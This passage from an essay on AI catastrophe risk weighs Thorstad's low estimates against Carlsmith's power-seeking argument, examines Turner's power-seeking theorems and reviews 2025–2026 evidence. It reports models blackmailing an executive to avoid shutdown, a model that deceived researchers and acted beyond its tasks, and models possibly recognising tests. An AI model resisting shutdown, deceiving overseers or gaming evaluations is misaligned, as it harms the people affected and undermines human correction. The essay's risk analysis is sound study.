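The last case resembles Thorstad's bank example. The formula also clarifies his distinction between Goal Realization, which requires only that *A* be large, and Goal Pursuit, which depends on the whole inequality. In Carlsmith's older example of the billion-dollar cheque across the street, *p* is close to 1 and *I* and *F* are close to zero. The two examples are compatible, and they support different conclusions about AI only if one assumes that taking over the world would be more like picking up the cheque or more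 like robbing the bank.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk, by Bostrom and by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, rely on the first assumption. The arguments concern a system so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little risk of failing. If it has been trained not to lie or kill, it can probably find a route that its training does not rule out. Whether it tries to take over then depends only on whether it would gain anything at all by doing so, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence suggests that it would. Bostrom's example of an AI that seizes the world to make sure it has produced one paperclip makes sense only if the AI risks and gives up almost nothing by doing so.

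Even then, Carlsmith finds gaps. A system might want to rule a flourishing kingdom but be able to conquer it only with nuclear weapons, which would leave a wasteland. It might also care about several things. He imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the week with their family. They could guarantee the paperclip by leaving home for a month to conquer the world, but they would probably stay at home. One can answer that a powerful enough system could have both, but this requires assuming that the system is even more powerful.

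Carlsmith thinks the argument is much less clear if takeover isn't easy. He knows of no very clean argument that weaker systems will seek power in harmful ways, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. Matthew Barnett, whom the commenter also cited, had argued in January 2024 that even an AI able to conquer the world might do better by trading and getting rich legally. In terms of the formula, he was arguing that *S* could be high.

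The account also suggests more ways to prevent a disaster. Societies reduce crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong, and Carlsmith expects a similar mixture to work for many AI systems. He still considers it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, especially if progress is fast, and he thinks AI agents already meet many of the conditions about planning and motives.

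### From "not established" to 0.1%

Carlsmith's concession brings him closer to Thorstad's 2026 conclusion that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but no closer to the 0.1% that Thorstad gave Alignment difficulty in 2021. When an argument for a claim fails, a reader should return to roughly the probability they would have given the claim without it. They should end at 0.1% only if they started near there or have strong evidence against the claim. A reader who started at 10% would need evidence about 111 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true.

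The failure to find a good argument is some evidence against the claim, because capable people have looked for years and would be more likely to have found one if the claim were true. But it is hard to see how this evidence could justify a factor of 111. Alignment could also be difficult for reasons unrelated to instrumental convergence. Carlsmith mentions that a system might come to value power for its own sake, although he treats this possibility as less central.

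Thorstad says that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a strong claim, so anyone who asserts it needs to give a correspondingly strong argument. This is a fair demand, but it does not determine what probability to give the claim when the demand goes unmet. Other reviewers with similar doubts gave very different probabilities. Garfinkel was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it and thought developers might easily select against power-seeking, but he gave Alignment difficulty 15%. Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the fact that humans are not especially power-seeking, and he gave Alignment difficulty 65%.

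Thorstad probably did start with a low probability, and he may not be unusual among philosophers. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says that almost all his readers are less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticises. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems because the arguments it criticised seemed too poor to deserve a reply, and some seemed close to "silly napkin-math". This is informal evidence from one profession, and an editor's contempt for an argument is not a reason to think its conclusion false.

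In the same comment, Thorstad explains why he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers. He does not think his arguments give adequate grounds for a number, and he expects referees would make him remove one. When he calls the arguments for a claim inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how badly those arguments fail and what probability follows. In December 2022, he had included the practice of stating credences, which he thought was often harmful, in a list of controversial topics for his blog. He does not reject credences themselves, and describes himself as fairly sympathetic to Bayesianism, the view that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability.

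By this standard, 0.00002% would not belong in one of Thorstad's papers. Giving it was not inconsistent, since Open Philanthropy asked him for a number. But his published work cannot be used to defend the number, because he wrote that work so that it would not depend on one.

Thorstad's wider case against longtermism does depend on the risk being low. He once told a reader that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own, and that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk should include arguing for an estimate a fair bit lower than that. Doubts about instrumental convergence alone may not lower the estimate that far. If they led Carlsmith to cut his probability for Alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%, and he kept his other answers from 2021, his overall estimate would still be about 1.3%.

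## Formal results and the behaviour of AI systems

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt, and Thorstad examines the version published in 2021. Since then, companies have built AI agents whose behaviour people can observe. Both kinds of evidence bear mainly on Alignment difficulty, the premise to which Thorstad gave a probability of 0.1%.

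### What Turner and colleagues proved

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. At each step, an agent chooses an action, moves to a new state and receives that state's reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The agents are optimal, meaning they always follow the plan with the highest total reward.

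Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

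In their main example, an agent starts at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The right-hand exit leads to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For a very patient agent, the left-hand room has a power of 7/12.

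These figures depend on the assumption about rewards, so Turner and colleagues count rearrangements in their theorems instead. A rearrangement reassigns a reward function's values among the states. If the options in one place include a relabelled copy of the options in another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first place as favour the second. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they write that most reward functions favour keeping options open over shutdown.

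In Thorstad's numerical example, shutdown is worth 3, both states in the left-hand room are worth 2, both in the right-hand room are worth 1, and the junction and the two entrances are worth 0. An agent with these values shuts itself down. If shutdown swaps values with one of the right-hand states, the agent goes right instead. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight values. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward strictly prefers shutdown in 321 of them, or about 19%.

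The result is not true by definition, since Turner and colleagues describe another small world in which one path leads to a state with more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice only a third of the time. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, because trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see the whole state of the world. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the theorems to many kinds of agents that do not choose optimally. Turner now thinks the original paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent aims at.

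### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad objects that the theorems concern a different claim from the one Carlsmith's argument needs, a problem he calls premise shifting. If AI systems avoid shutdown, people might be unable to stop one that was already trying to take over, but it does not follow that any system would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they admit that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower anyone.

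Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open. Against this, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agents seek power in the sense the theorems define. But an agent has that kind of power whenever it is well placed to achieve its goals, even if those goals are to benefit humanity or save the whales.

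Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Avoiding shutdown is still relevant to High-impact failures, because Carlsmith counts self-preservation as a form of power-seeking. A system that resists correction while pursuing a modest goal could do great damage even if it does not try to control people.

Thorstad also doubts that the threat is durable, meaning hard for developers to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has nine states with random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can stay in any of them, and the left-hand room does not exist. Dreamland then has a power of 9/10, compared with 2/3 for the right-hand room. The chance that the best place to stay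 is in Dreamland is 9 in 11, up from 1 in 3 for the single shutdown state. By the reasoning of the theorems, most agents should now choose to enter Dreamland and stay there counting sheep.

If Turner and colleagues accept this conclusion, developers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same, then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state gives little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

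A defender could answer that goals usually concern things that vary among the states outside Dreamland, such as whether a patient recovers. An agent with such goals would avoid both shutdown and Dreamland. This seems a good answer, but it replaces counting states with an assumption about what AI systems will care about.

Thorstad's last challenge is what he calls the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a rearrangement that only swaps pairs of states. An agent acts on the values it has, so other arrangements that would make it avoid shutdown matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of arrangements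 that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but does not make him more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, though they think choosing one may be hard. In his 2024 version of the paper, Thorstad replies that anyone who claims it may be hard has to argue for that. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show at most that they should use some judgment.

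Thorstad's own analogy also needs support, because it assumes that training shapes an AI system's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. They point out that Gallow's negative results assume an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Thorstad relies on Gallow, so part of his case has the same weakness he finds in the theorems.

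The theorems support Goal Realization, since in many simple worlds staying active serves more goals than shutting down. They also give a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about how an agent acquired its goals. But developers choose how an agent is trained, and the theorems don't show which goals a particular kind of training will produce. They therefore give little reason to raise an estimate of Alignment difficulty, though their limitations don't justify lowering it to 0.1%.

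### How severe misalignment would have to be

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad also considers the informal argument that AI systems will seek power because they will be misaligned. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned and harmless. He describes two forms that could be severe enough:

- Catastrophic underweighting: the system considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should.
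- Rapid swamping: the system values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of human disempowerment.

For example, a system might value disempowerment at −1,000 and each paperclip at 1. If it could make a million paperclips by taking over, their value would far outweigh its objection to doing so.

Thorstad discusses two ways training can go wrong. The first is reward mis-specification, in which developers reward something other than what they want. An agent that lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system, meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, was rewarded for the red brick's height and learned to turn the brick over instead of stacking it. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. An agent that had learned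 to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where there were many, then caused deforestation in new environments.

Thorstad argues that these systems were very simple and that their failures were not nearly severe enough. He expects more capable systems that have experienced more situations to make fewer such mistakes. He also thinks language models understand human values too well to misread instructions so badly. He tested this on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies.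 When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model would not misunderstand the request in the way Russell describes, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do. Thorstad named the harmful plan himself, so the model only had to recognise that it was wrong, and it gave up nothing by refusing. In the 2024 version, Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and his test mostly measures understanding. He also acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so. A better test would have a model act when doing the right thing conflicts with its other aims.

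### Tests and incidents

Anthropic ran such tests in 2025, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of its account. In one scenario, models managed a fictional company's email and could learn from it that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut them down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it. Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

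Critics objected that the scenario was contrived, since the compromising information was readily available and the model had few other ways to prevent its replacement. Anthropic called the scenarios artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was being tested (6.5%). This makes it less likely that it did so only because it suspected a test and treated the scenario as fiction. It also means that good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test.

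The experiment is relevant to Alignment difficulty, because companies had trained these models to be harmless and still released them. It also shows that a model can identify why an action is wrong and take it anyway, which Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not show. But a model that blackmails one person might still refuse to disempower humanity, so the results do not demonstrate catastrophic underweighting.

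A more recent case arose during a company's normal work. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. This is only one model, but OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so it is evidence against Thorstad's expectation that misalignment will shrink as systems become more capable.

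The case is some evidence against High-impact failures, because OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a product it wanted to sell, which is how Carlsmith hoped testing would work. But outsiders can only learn about failures that companies detect. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have escaped its notice. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk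 of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

Thorstad can agree that the current risk is low, but this reason gives little support to his 0.1% estimate. That estimate concerns how hard alignment will be for any APS system that people could build by 2070, and limits on capability may disappear long before then. Better evidence may also be slow to arrive. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control, and that training may only teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

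However, imperfect motives need not lead to disaster. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* compares AI systems with alien motives to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. The comparison supports Thorstad's point that the degree of misalignment matters. Yet the essay calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in systems smarter than humans.

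### Incentives after five years

In 2021, Thorstad assigned the Incentives premise a probability of only 20%. In his 2024 paper, he still listed possible financial and political objections to it, but the 2026 version leaves them out. Companies now use AI agents widely in their own work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

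These agents meet much of Carlsmith's definition. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete, about half the time, some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. Tasks this long require agentic planning. The blackmail experiment also suggests some strategic awareness, since the models worked out a way to prevent their own shutdown and acted on the plan.

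Advanced capability is harder to judge because it means outperforming the best humans, while METR compares models with skilled people who may not be the best. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Current agents are therefore probably close to being APS systems, if they are not already.

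Narrower tools might still do the same work, but companies have chosen to deploy general models, in which usefulness and strategic awareness come together. Thorstad's 20% would be hard to defend today, and his 75% for Timelines also looks low. But if he gave both premises 100% and kept his other four answers, his estimate would only rise from 0.000022% to about 0.00015%, or 1 in 680,000.

None of this evidence tests Disempowerment directly. An experiment with a fictional company cannot show how governments would respond to a trillion dollars of real damage, or whether many AI systems would act together. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model shows that one developer responded to a warning before any disaster, when it could still decline to release the system. But Disempowerment depends on whether people could regain control of systems that are already in use and resisting human control.
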